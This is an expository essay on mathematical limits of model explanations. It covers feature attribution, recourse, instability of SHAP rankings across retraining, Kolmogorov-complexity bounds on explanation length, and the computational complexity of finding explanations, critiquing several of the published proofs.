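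For users who can change several features at once, Fokkema and colleagues give sufficient but not necessary conditions for combining recourse with continuity. If the model is continuous and the user can change any feature, both properties are possible when the accepted inputs form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Pointing each user to the nearest accepted input then provides recourse and is continuous. Every linear model meets these conditions, so the theorem does not affect a bank that compares a weighted score with a cut-off. The picture check does not meet them, because it accepts two separate ranges. Fokkema and colleagues expect the two properties to conflict for most models more complex than linear ones, including decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with one squared feature added.

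When the explanation is meant to provide recourse, they recommend keeping recourse and giving up robustness. Pointing to the nearest accepted input always provides recourse if any is available, and under mild conditions the advice changes abruptly only where two accepted inputs are tied for nearest. Such points usually make up a negligible part of the input space, but many people may be close to one of them. In the picture check, a user at d = −1 would be told "darker" and a user at d = 1 would be told "lighter". This seems a minor drawback, since either user could follow either piece of advice.

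Giving up the single attribution may be an even smaller sacrifice. The method could list every direction that works, so that users near the middle learn about both. The list still gains or loses an entry at −23 and 23, but neighbours always share at least one option. Or the explanation could use a more abstract feature, so that everyone is advised to increase the contrast. Fokkema and colleagues suggest both approaches but describe them as preliminary.

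### Too few numbers, too simple a formula

An attribution can also fail because it is too small to hold everything we ask of it. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, where it computes

w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D + b

from D weights and a constant b, called a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider two demands on an attribution with D numbers. Weak dependence says that the attribution must stay the same throughout a region, because the model treats the features in the same way there. Completeness, in a looser sense than before, says that some rule must recover the output from the attribution and the input. Gradients satisfy weak dependence and Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness.

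As a consequence, Integrated Gradients can give odd results. For example, a model might compute x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 6 at the input (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking of the two features reverses, even though the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both inputs.

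Srinivas and Fleuret prove by counting that no attribution meets both requirements. The linear formula in a region has D + 1 numbers and the attribution has D, so two different formulas must share an attribution. Completeness then requires those formulas to agree at every input in the region, which is impossible because they are different.

The theorem is correct if the attribution must vary continuously with the weights and the bias, but the proof leaves out this premise, which its counting step needs. Without it, a single real number can encode both a weight and a bias by alternating their digits, so that a weight of 0.27 and a bias of 0.81 become 0.2871. An attribution coded this way would satisfy both demands as written but would be useless as an explanation. The conflict also disappears for networks without biases and for comparisons with a baseline in the same linear region.

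The obvious thing to drop is the limit of one number per feature. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the output of a ReLU network equals

Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ,

where the second sum covers every bias in the network. The gradients and the bias terms together satisfy both demands. But the explanation now has a number for every bias as well as every feature, and a large network has a great many. To get something people can look at, Srinivas and Fleuret combine these numbers into one image, which, as they acknowledge, cannot satisfy both demands either.

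*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result about methods such as SHAP and LIME, which remove features and observe how the output changes. In its example, a doctor's AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and assigns weights of 1, 1 and 2 to test results A, B and C. The doctor expects the system to recommend 2 units without C, but it recommends 3 and assigns A and B weights of 1.5 each. The weights in each explanation sum to the recommended dose, but the doctor could not have predicted the second explanation from the first.

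One impossibility result concerns three properties. In its terms, an explanation is consistent if the same formula serves for every combination of present and absent features, efficient if the formula gives the model's output for the case at hand, and interpretable if the formula belongs to a chosen class, such as weighted sums. The conflict between them follows almost directly from these definitions. A single formula that gives the right output for every combination is the same function as the model, so if the model is not in the chosen class, the formula cannot be either.

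A slightly larger class may be enough here. If each test result adds 1 unit and A and B together add one more, the formula A + B + C + AB gives 4 units with all three results and 3 without C, so it meets all three demands with one extra term. When the interactions are too complicated for that, Zhang and colleagues suggest describing the simpler terms correctly and accepting an error from the rest, or using several formulas for different neighbourhoods. On ImageNet photographs, nine formulas gave an error 31.8 times smaller than that of Integrated Gradients when at most one of 16 image segments was hidden.

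### Equally good models that disagree

All these conflicts concern a single model, but the bank may train its model again on the same data and get different attributions. Caraker and colleagues study rankings of features by overall importance, for example by average absolute SHAP value. They make three demands:

- Faithful: if feature j has a higher attribution than feature k in a model, the ranking puts j above k.
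- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up.

Their premise is the Rashomon property, named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. It says that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which j has the higher attribution and another in which k does. The proof takes four lines:

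1. Let j have the higher attribution in model f, and k in model f′.
2. A complete ranking puts one of them first, say j. (The other case is the same with f and f′ exchanged.)
3. A stable ranking must then put j first for f′ as well.
4. A faithful ranking must put k first for f′, which is a contradiction.

The proof does not need completeness. Faithfulness as defined already requires ranking j above k for one model and k above j for the other, which no fixed ranking can do, and a tie counts as unfaithful to both. If we weaken faithfulness to require only that the ranking never contradict a model, a method can have any two of the three properties but not all three. For example, a ranking with ties can then be faithful and stable, though not complete.

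With either definition, a fixed ranking cannot match two models whose feature rankings differ. This matters only if such models exist and are equally good. They must exist when two features are interchangeable in the data, meaning that swapping their columns does not change how they relate to each other, to the other features or to the outcome. If a model relies more on one of these features, swapping the two inputs gives a model that is exactly as accurate and relies more on the other.

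Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make them so. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much. They also state a theorem that the Rashomon property holds for any positive correlation when the training algorithm treats features symmetrically, but the proof works only if the data are symmetric too. The clearest real example of an unstable pair comes from breast cancer data, where two measurements of cell nuclei, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order had a flip rate of 48 per cent over 50 models, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

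Caraker and colleagues' main example is a loan model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. SHAP might identify income as the main reason for a refusal after one training run and the debt ratio after another, so the letter to the applicant would depend on a random seed. They call this a coin flip, but in their own test on synthetic loan data, the two features changed places only 8 per cent of the time, despite a correlation of 0.99. The results were more concerning in another of their simulations, which included several correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. In that simulation, 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models produced it.

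### A survey of 77 datasets

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. Each model adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. For every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, the researchers counted how many models ranked the two in the less common order. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10 per cent of the models (at least 3 of the 20) did so for at least one pair.

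By this standard 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, were unstable. The figure was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest, which usually have many more pairs that could flip. In a check on eight of the datasets with three training configurations, between 50 and 75 per cent were unstable.

The survey counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one unstable pair of features, and that pair may be near the bottom of the ranking. It therefore did not measure how often the most important feature changes, although Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that this happens in 68 per cent of the datasets. They also call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because a survey using 20 models will often miss a pair that flips just over 10 per cent of the time. But the survey can also overcount. By their calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of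 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such independent pairs, it would have a 79 per cent chance of being counted as unstable.

The seed matters only if training involves randomness. When the researchers turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models trained on the breast cancer data gave identical rankings. Training each model on a different 80 per cent of the rows made 45 of the 435 pairs unstable again. A bank that fixes its seed can reproduce today's ranking but may still get a different one when it adds next year's loans.

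### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose to train many models, average each feature's attribution over them, and report a tie when a statistical test finds no clear difference. The bank's deployed model stays as it is. Suppose two features differ by Δ on average and the difference has a standard deviation of σ from one model to the next. An average over M models reduces the standard deviation to σ/√M, so keeping the chance of a reversed order at 5 per cent takes about

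M = 2.71 σ²/Δ²

models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which gives M ≈ 120. Caraker and colleagues report that the order still flipped 29.8 per cent of the time with averages over 25 models and never with averages over 50. The second result means little, because they had trained only 50 models and could form only one average of all of them.

An attribution averaged over many models also serves a different purpose from an attribution for one model. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer isn't interested in the chance effects of one training run, and should probably accept ties. A refused applicant was assessed by one particular model, and the average partly describes models that never processed the application. For the applicant, dropping the requirement of stability under retraining loses the least. Caraker and colleagues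 similarly recommend the average for describing what models of a certain kind learn, and a single model's attributions, with a warning about instability, for debugging a deployed model.

### What a computer-checked proof certifies

Caraker and colleagues wrote their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, expanding the project from 49 to 305 theorems and lemmas in one session. If a proof passes the check, its conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, no matter who wrote the proof. The check does not show that the axioms are true of real models, or that a definition of "faithful" captures what people mean by the word.

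The gap is easy to see in their theorem about boosted trees. Some of the project's 16 axioms say how often training will use each of two features with correlation ρ. It follows that the dominant feature's attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, and that this should also be the ratio of how often the trees use the two features. The researchers measured that second ratio in trained models with trees of four different depths:

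| Correlation ρ | Ratio implied by the axioms | Measured ratio, depending on tree depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.26 to 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.30 to 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 1.32 to 2.62 |

Lean confirms that the middle column follows from the axioms, but the last column shows that the axioms greatly overestimate the effect at high correlations. Caraker and colleagues add a correction that fits the shallowest trees fairly well, and they advise treating the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

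The central impossibility theorem uses none of the 16 axioms. It assumes the Rashomon property, so anyone who applies the theorem must first show that their models have this property. Another version, also without axioms, makes two simpler assumptions, that one feature in each group dominates in any given model and that training can make any feature in the group the dominant one. The impossibility for boosted trees needs four axioms, and the ratio needs nine. Only the results on how averages converge and on how many models a stability test requires use all 16.

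Writing the axioms in Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original versions. Under one axiom, each feature in a group dominates equally often in any collection of models, which is false for a collection that contains the same model many times. Under another, the features' attributions have equal totals in any collection, which contradicted the axioms about how often training uses each feature. The researchers fixed both axioms by restricting them to balanced collections.

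Contradictions of this kind are serious because any statement follows from contradictory axioms, and the checker would accept the proof. The researchers ruled out further contradictions among the 14 axioms about models and attributions by constructing an example, with four features and four models, that satisfies all of them. Experiments like the one in the table are needed to test whether the axioms describe the models that people train.

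### The fairness theorems

Caraker and colleagues compare their result with two theorems from 2017, by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues, about the fairness of risk predictions. The conflict in those theorems shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose a bank assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Refused | 50 | 20 |
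| Refused and would default | 40 | 16 |
| Refused but would repay | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The bank treats both groups alike on two measures, since 80 per cent of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted, and it refuses 80 per cent of those who would default. But an applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be refused in group A as in the other group. When groups have different default rates, all three measures can be equal across the groups only in special cases, such as when the bank never refuses anyone who would repay.

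People kept asking for fairness after these theorems, but they had to say which criterion they meant and argue about which errors matter most in a particular decision. A creditworthy applicant will care most about wrongful refusals, while a lender may care more about whether a refusal implies the same risk of default in every group.

Theorems about explanations require the same kind of choice, but they usually leave more options. A bank has to grant or refuse each loan, so it cannot satisfy two conflicting criteria by making two decisions, but it can give two explanations. Under Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, it can still tell an applicant about two routes to approval. Caraker and colleagues' theorem does not rule out ranking the reasons for the current model's decision and marking those whose order might change after retraining.

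## Why a completely faithful explanation may have to be long

Several of the conflicts between properties disappear if the explanation can be longer, for example if it lists two routes to approval or gives a number for every bias in the network. But people have limited time to read. A completely faithful explanation determines the model's output on every input, and its minimum length depends on how many other models it must rule out.

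### Counting explanations

Suppose a model reads three yes-or-no answers from a form and makes a yes-or-no decision. People can fill in the form in 2³ = 8 ways, and the model can decide each case either way, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. There are only 2⁴ = 16 different four-bit explanations, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. If an explanation has to determine all eight decisions, it can describe only one model, so at least 240 models have no four-bit explanation. Eight bits are enough for every model, because each bit can record one decision.

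There are 1,048,576 ways to fill in a form with 20 yes-or-no questions, and a full list of a model's decisions has one bit for each. Some models have much shorter explanations, such as "refuse anyone who answers yes to at least three questions". But there are fewer than 2ᵏ strings shorter than k bits, so in any language for writing explanations, fewer than one in a thousand possible models has an explanation more than ten bits shorter than the full list. Banks do not choose their models at random, however, so counting alone cannot show that a particular model lacks a short explanation.

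### The shortest program

The relevant measure for a particular function f is its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x. The rule about three yes answers has a short program, while a list of a million decisions with no pattern needs a program about as long as the list.

The definition depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest Python program for f has 5,000 bits. We can write a Python interpreter in C and attach the Python program to it. If the interpreter has c bits, the complexity of f in C is at most about 5,000 + c. The same interpreter works for every function, so c does not depend on f. The same argument works for going from C to Python.

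The constant can be large, however. Someone could add a one-letter command to Python that runs the bank's model, and in that language the model's complexity would be a few bits. Calling a particular model complex therefore assumes an ordinary language without such a command. Also, no algorithm can compute the complexity of every function. The length of any program for f is an upper bound on K(f), and the size of a neural network's file is a bound of this kind, but the shortest program may be far shorter.

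### A simpler function must differ somewhere

Rao counts an explanation as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most a threshold k, which represents how much people can take in. Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, an explanation with lower complexity than the model must differ from it on at least one input.

The theorem allows the disagreement to be very small. Rao's lower bound on the worst-case error is the smallest possible distance between an output of the model and a different output. For yes-or-no decisions, the explanation must therefore get at least one decision wrong. For a model that returns a probability, the bound is practically zero, because another output can be arbitrarily close. Rounding the bank's estimates to two decimal places may make the function simpler, and it changes no estimate by more than 0.005. Rao also states that a simpler explanation must have a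 positive average error, which is not true in general. If the model is complex only in how it treats applications that nobody submits, a simple explanation can be wrong about those and still have an average error of zero.

Rao has a stronger result for random functions. If we choose a yes-or-no function of n bits at random, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ every sufficiently short explanation gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. Rao states this for explanations up to almost the full length of the list of decisions, which is too strong. An explanation could list the correct decisions for 60 per cent of the inputs and give the more common decision for all the rest, and it would be wrong about at most 20 per cent. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the full length, which is about 189,000 bits for the form with 20 questions. So for almost all functions,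 even a rough explanation has to be long. Training may never produce such a function, though, because a model that behaved like a random function would be useless for predicting anything.

### Smooth functions and small neighbourhoods

Models in use tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Rao considers functions of d features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, whose output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. To explain such a function to within an error of δ, we can divide the input space into a grid of equal cubes, with m cubes along each side, and state the model's output at the centre of each cube. No point is further than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cube, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). Setting m to L√d/(2δ), rounded up, keeps the error within δ. The grid has mᵈ cubes, which grows exponentially with the number of features.

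The construction shows only what length is enough, so it doesn't support Rao's conclusion that explanations of models with many features have to be long. For example, the average of the features is a smooth function with a one-line explanation, however many features there are. Rao also gives a lower bound, but it grows only in proportion to d. As stated, it cannot hold for every smooth function, because constant functions are smooth and can be explained very briefly.

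A different argument, which is not in Rao's paper, shows that the exponential growth is real for some smooth functions. Divide the space into mᵈ cubes again, and suppose that the model has either a small peak or a small dip at the centre of each cube and returns to zero at the cube's edges. The peaks can be L/(2m) high without breaking the limit on how fast the output changes. An explanation whose error is smaller than this height shows, for every cube, whether it contains a peak or a dip. There are 2 to the power mᵈ such patterns, so by the same counting as before, some of them need an explanation of at least mᵈ bits. With L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the two calculations give:

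| Number of features | Cubes that are enough for every such function | Bits that some such functions need |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 81 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 729 |
| 10 | About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | About 3.5 × 10⁹ |

The functions in the last column have an independent peak or dip in every corner of the input space, and neither calculation shows that trained models look like this. Rao also points out that real data often vary in fewer ways than they have features. If examples with 1,000 features lie on a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent in the upper bound falls from 1,000 to 10, although the table shows that even 10 can be too many.

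An explanation of a single decision needs to be accurate only near one input. Any global explanation also works locally, so the local one never has to be longer, and it can be much shorter. The output cannot change by more than δ within a distance δ/L of the applicant's file, so a single number describes it there to within δ. For the applicant with an estimate of 0.35, the explanation could be "for any application within 0.05 of yours, the estimate is between 0.30 and 0.40". The length of this explanation does not depend on the number of features.

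Rao's theorem on local explanations covers neighbourhoods of any radius r and states that the explanation's length grows only with log(Lr/δ). The proof works only up to the radius δ/L. Beyond that, it divides the neighbourhood into small regions and uses a program that returns the right value for each, but it does not count the bits needed to store those values. The model's output can have many peaks and dips in a larger neighbourhood, just as it can in the whole space. The proof therefore guarantees a short local explanation only where the model hardly changes, and an applicant who wants to get from 0.35 to 0.5 has to look beyond that region.

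### Why a good model might have to be complex

The complexity gap theorem matters only if the model is complex, and a bank could in principle avoid it by using a simple model. Suzuki and Wang give a reason why some models cannot be simple. They prove that four conditions conflict:

- The environment is complex: the right answers have high Kolmogorov complexity even for someone who knows the questions.
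- The model performs well: it gives the right answers a high probability.
- The explanation is completely faithful.
- People can understand the explanation, which requires it to be short.

Write Q(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Performance depends on the log-perplexity, −log₂ Q(y|x). This is 0 if the model is certain to give the right answer, 1 if it does so with probability 1/2, and about 10 if the probability is 1/1000. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x, and let ℓ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with question x. Then

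−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the question or the answer. The same inequality holds on average over the questions and answers that occur in the environment.

The proof turns the explanation into a program for the answer y. Because the explanation is completely faithful, a computer can use it to work out the probability of every possible answer. If the answers are laid out along a line of length 1, each taking up a stretch as long as its probability, then pointing to a stretch of length q takes about −log₂ q bits, because each bit halves the part of the line that remains. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. Together, the explanation and these extra bits form a program for y, so their total length cannot be less than C(y|x).

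Looking inside the network does not avoid the inequality. Suzuki and Wang note that the theorem also applies to explanations of the network's internal activity, because one can treat that activity as part of the output.

### One answer at a time

Suzuki and Wang do not put numbers into the inequality, but suppose the shortest program for the right answer has 3,000 bits and the model gives that answer with probability 1/2. If we ignore c, the explanation needs at least 2,976 bits, which is about 425 characters at 7 bits each. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who read day and night could get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, an explanation of 2,976 bits would take less than half a minute to read.

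The shortest program that produces a single answer is never much longer than the answer itself, because a program can always contain the answer and print it. An explanation can also just quote the answer. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, that quotation is a completely faithful explanation of how it responds to that question. For the loan applicant, "your estimate was 0.35" would be enough. Most people who ask for an explanation ask about one decision, so a short explanation can be completely faithful in this sense. But it is nearly worthless because, as Günther and colleagues pointed out, the applicant already knew the output.

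The constant c weakens the requirement further. In the proof, c includes three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. If this program is even 1,000 bits (125 bytes) long, the inequality requires nothing in the example.

### A million answers at once

The inequality becomes much stronger if we apply it to many questions together. Suzuki and Wang do not do this, but their definition of a model allows it, since a system that answers a million questions at once is also a model. The explanation then has to cover the model's behaviour on all the questions.

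Suppose a chatbot gives out the telephone numbers of a million people, and the telephone company assigned the ten-digit numbers at random. One number contains about 33.2 bits, so a short explanation is enough for a single question. All the numbers together contain about 33.2 million bits, and the total log-perplexity plus the length of the explanation cannot be much less than that. In the table, a chatbot that guesses gives every ten-digit number the same probability.

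| Chatbot | Average log-perplexity per question | Length of the shortest complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every number | 0 bits | About 33.2 million bits |
| Knows the first half of the alphabetical list and guesses the rest | 16.6 bits | About 16.6 million bits |
| Guesses every number | 33.2 bits | One sentence |

Reading 33.2 million bits would take about three days without a break, and reading an explanation covering a billion people would take about eight years. So the batch version, unlike the version for single answers, can require an explanation that nobody has time to read.

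But the inequality requires a long explanation only when the answers are both complex and predictable. Suppose the right answer to every question is a new series of 3,000 coin tosses. Such answers are almost always complex, but nobody can predict them, so the best possible model gives every series the same probability. Its log-perplexity is 3,000 bits, which accounts for the whole right-hand side of the inequality. "Every series is equally likely" is then a short and completely faithful explanation of the model.

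Kolmogorov complexity differs from entropy, which is the lowest average log-perplexity that any model can achieve. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) illustrates the difference with a source that can send only two messages. The source's entropy is at most 1 bit, but both messages can be as complex as one likes. Suzuki and Wang use an even simpler case, an environment with a single, very complex answer, to prove that the gap between average complexity and entropy can be arbitrarily large. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the same example and attributes the gap to the complexity of the distribution itself, since anyone who knows the distribution can reconstruct the answer.

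However many questions we include in a batch, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than K(P), the complexity of the rule that links questions to right answers. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that the average complexity of an outcome drawn from a computable distribution P is at least the entropy H(P) and at most H(P) + K(P), up to a constant. No model's average log-perplexity is below H(P). For the telephone numbers, K(P) is about 33.2 million bits. If the company had instead calculated each number from the person's name with a short formula, K(P) would be small and the formula would be the explanation, even if the numbers looked random to everyone else.

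For real chatbots, then, it matters whether the right answers to people's questions follow from a short rule. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short rule produces these answers, and cite the fact that programs could not generate good text before large language models. They acknowledge that no calculation can confirm the hypothesis. The history is weak evidence, since people may have failed to find a short program that exists. A better reason is that a useful chatbot has to know birthdays, place names and the side effects of drugs, which nobody can derive from a formula. The inequality does not determine how many bits of such facts a good model needs, which is still an open question.

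Even if the rule is very complex, a nearly perfect model may have a short explanation. Suzuki and Wang prove this with a rule that moves a tiny amount of probability from one output to an extremely complex one. The exact rule is complex because it specifies that output, but a model without this change predicts almost equally well. A bank might likewise find that a slightly less accurate model has a far shorter complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang accept that complete faithfulness may be achievable where a simpler model can replace the original.

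### From long to incomprehensible

Suzuki and Wang connect length to understanding by assuming that nobody can understand an excessively long explanation, whatever it contains. They do not claim that short explanations are always easy to understand. If the assumption holds, proving that no short explanation exists is enough to show that no understandable one exists, without defining understanding. This inference is valid, so the argument depends on whether an explanation really must be short to be understood.

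They support the assumption with figures on human capacity. A network with 7 billion parameters, stored with 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read at their rate. The record for memorising the digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. But the parameters are only one complete explanation of the network, and there may be shorter ones. A network of this size that had merely learned to repeat its input would fill just as large a file and have a one-line explanation. (Finding the short explanation of a large network may be very costly, which is a separate problem.)

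People also understand many long texts one part at a time. Suzuki and Wang consider the related objection that an explanation consisting of "01" written a million times would be long but easy to understand. They reply that a very short program can replace such a text, so if there is no short explanation, there is no long and regular one either. This reply covers repetitive texts, but a text can be well organised without being repetitive. No short program can replace the random telephone directory, yet anyone can understand how the chatbot works: it finds the name and returns the number next to it. Someone who understands this cannot say what the chatbot will answer without looking it up, but that takes only a few seconds. Similarly, no engineer has a whole operating system in mind, but an engineer can find the part that controls the printer and work out what it does. The length of a complete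 explanation does not settle whether neural networks divide into parts that people can follow separately. Researchers have to find that out by studying networks.

How long an explanation has to be also depends on what the reader already knows. For someone who has the directory, "it uses the directory" is a complete explanation. In the inequality, this knowledge is part of the program that interprets explanations, so it counts toward the constant c. A program that interprets explanations in ordinary English has to contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, so c could be larger than all the other terms.

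Low complexity does not guarantee understanding either. A short program can play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game and picking the best move. The program would take impossibly long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so perfect chess counts as simple. It has a short, completely faithful explanation, but that explanation would not help anyone see why a particular move is good. Suzuki and Wang mention running time as a subject for later work.

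They also leave open how much shorter an explanation can be if it is only approximately faithful. The reduction can vary greatly. An explanation that gets 99 per cent of the random telephone numbers right needs about 99 per cent of the full length. If a loan model follows a simple rule with a few thousand odd exceptions, leaving out the exceptions could remove nearly all of the explanation's length, and the average error might still be tiny.

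Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend partial explanations. Since people usually cannot change the environment and do not want to give up good performance or explanations they can understand, they should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of the model's behaviour that matter for the application. Rao similarly advises choosing an acceptable error and length for each purpose, and using local explanations for complicated models with many features. (Both papers also draw conclusions for regulation, which depend on what the law asks for.)

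An explanation can leave things out without saying anything false. Rao's definition doesn't allow for this, because it treats an explanation as a function with an output for every input, so any simplification has to be wrong somewhere. But "The chatbot always returns a ten-digit number" is short and true for every question. "The bank refuses everyone with a credit score below 500" may be equally exact, though it doesn't say what happens to everyone else. An auditor who wants to know whether a model ever breaks a certain rule needs only one such statement and a way to verify it, not a complete explanation.

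## Explanations that exist but may be too costly to find

The obvious way for an auditor to find a short explanation of a model is to try every candidate. Suppose the explanation is a circuit of 10 neurons. A network with 50 neurons has about 10 billion subsets of that size, which a computer testing a billion per second would check in about 10 seconds. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³, and the same computer would need more than 8 million years. The search would still succeed eventually, so this problem is different from an undecidable one.

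A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. A road network has an enormous number of possible routes, but a navigation system finds the shortest one quickly because it can rule out most of them without checking each one. Nobody can yet prove that the problems in this section have no similarly fast method. Researchers instead prove that such a method would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems, for which nobody has found one.

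### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have a fast algorithm. The class NP contains those where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Can this applicant reverse the decision by changing at most three answers on the form?" is in NP, because a computer can check any proposed changes by running the model on the new form. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are in NP, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

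For some questions about explanations, even checking an answer is hard. One example is whether ten answers on a form with 50 yes-or-no questions guarantee a refusal, whatever the other 40 answers are. Those 40 answers have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. A single combination that leads to approval proves that the ten answers don't guarantee the refusal, but there is generally no equally short proof that they do. Problems of this kind make up the class coNP.

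Asking whether any set of ten answers guarantees the refusal combines both difficulties, because there are 10 billion sets and checking just one is already a coNP problem. This pattern ("there is a set such that, for all completions, …") is typical of the class Σ₂ᵖ (sigma-p-2). Even with a device that solved every NP problem instantly, one would still have to search through the sets. Counting how many of the 1.1 trillion combinations lead to approval belongs to another class, #P, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

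### The same question about three kinds of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) used these classes to test the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to explain than neural networks. It compared three kinds of model that take yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no decision: perceptrons, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold; decision diagrams, which are like decision trees whose branches may rejoin; and multilayer networks of ReLU units.

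| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do any k features guarantee it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions get approval? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Perceptrons allow a shortcut in the first three rows. Suppose the bank gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 each for two other features, and approves anyone with at least 7 points. One applicant has all five features and 12 points. We can find the smallest set that guarantees approval by adding features in order of points, largest first, without trying all 32 possible sets. The job alone guarantees only 5 points, but the job and the home guarantee 8, so the smallest set has two features.

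Multilayer networks don't allow such an ordering, because they can represent any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which is a logical NOT. One that computes max(0, x + y − 1) returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is an AND. With enough of these units, we can build a network that returns 1 exactly when a given formula is true. Checking whether the network always returns 0 then means checking whether the formula can never be true, and no fast method is known for that.

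Finding the smallest explanation, the problem in the third row, is NP-complete for decision trees as well as decision diagrams, even though trees are a standard example of an interpretable model. It is still easy to get some explanation from a tree, because the tests along the applicant's path guarantee the decision. The difficulty in the last row is also less serious for perceptrons than it looks. Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count for a perceptron to within any chosen percentage, which is not possible for multilayer networks under standard assumptions.

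A bank cannot avoid this difficulty by converting its network into a decision diagram. If the conversion could always be done quickly, the first row of the table would imply a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

Barceló and colleagues do not claim that interpretability should be defined by how much computation it takes to find explanations. By this measure, a perceptron with a million weights is highly interpretable, although few people would want to read through the weights.

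### One decision or all decisions

The table concerns explanations of a single decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare these with explanations of the whole model. Their global version asks for a set of features that settles the decision for every applicant once their values are known. One might expect this to be harder, but for two of the three kinds of model it is easier:

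| Smallest sufficient set of features | For one decision | For all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |

A single decision can have a huge number of explanations. If a bank approves anyone with at least 10 yes answers out of 20, an applicant with 20 yes answers has 184,756 smallest explanations, because any 10 of those answers guarantee approval. The global version has only one minimal answer, the list of features that can ever change a decision, so we can test features one at a time instead of searching through combinations.

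For perceptrons, testing whether a single feature matters can be computationally hard. Suppose all weights are whole numbers, a feature has weight 1, and the threshold is 1,000. The feature matters only if some selection of the other weights adds up to exactly 999. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

An explanation that is easier to compute is not always more useful. In a trained network, almost every feature probably changes some decision, so a global list of the features that matter would include almost all of them. Other questions that take little computation have more informative answers. Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature belongs to every sufficient set for a decision exactly when changing that feature alone reverses the decision, which can be checked by running the model once.

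### Exact SHAP values

SHAP averages over combinations of features instead of searching for one set, but there are so many combinations that exact values can be just as hard to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing them is #P-hard even for logistic regression with independent features. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. The problem is hard partly because of completeness, which means that SHAP values add up to f(x) − E[f(X)]. Anyone who has the values can therefore calculate the average output E[f(X)]. With n yes-or-no features, this is an average over 2ⁿ inputs, and computing it is #P-hard. Without the curve, the problem is trivial because each feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its average.

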